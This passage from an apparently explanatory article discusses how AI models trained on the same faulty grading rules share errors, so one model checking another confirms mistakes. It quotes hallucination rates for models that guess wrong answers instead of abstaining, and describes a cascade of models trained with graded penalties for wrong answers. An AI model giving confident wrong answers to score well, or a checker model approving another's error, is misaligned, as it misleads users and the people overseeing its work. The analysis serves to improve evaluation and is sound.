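The risk is greatest when one model checks another's work. If both learned from the same faulty grading rule or answer key, the checker will tend to approve the other model's error, and their agreement will look like confirmation. Checking the work against something outside the models, such as a measurement or the original source of a definition, provides better evidence than another model's approval.

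Models from different developers still behave differently. The website Live in the Future quotes hallucination rates from an Artificial Analysis test of 86 per cent for GPT-5.5, 50 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 36 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7. The rate is how often a model gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining when it did not answer correctly. These figures are second-hand, but if they are right, companies that compete on the same benchmarks have trained models with very different tendencies to guess. Choosing among the models or combining them can still help, as voting did for some of the trios of coding agents.

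Fixing a shared standard can also correct many models at once. If the main benchmarks penalised wrong answers, every developer that competes on them would have a reason to retrain its models. The two SWE-bench audits are a reason to check a replacement standard before everyone adopts it.

Unlike network programs, AI models can work together without following the same rules, so developers can train them under different ones. Mohamadi and colleagues trained five versions of a model with penalties from 0 to 10 for a wrong answer. They gave each logic puzzle to the most cautious version first and passed it to a less cautious one whenever a version abstained. This method solved 88.1 per cent of the puzzles, with an average of 2.2 attempts each. But all five versions learned from the same set of answers, so a mistake in that set could have affected them all.
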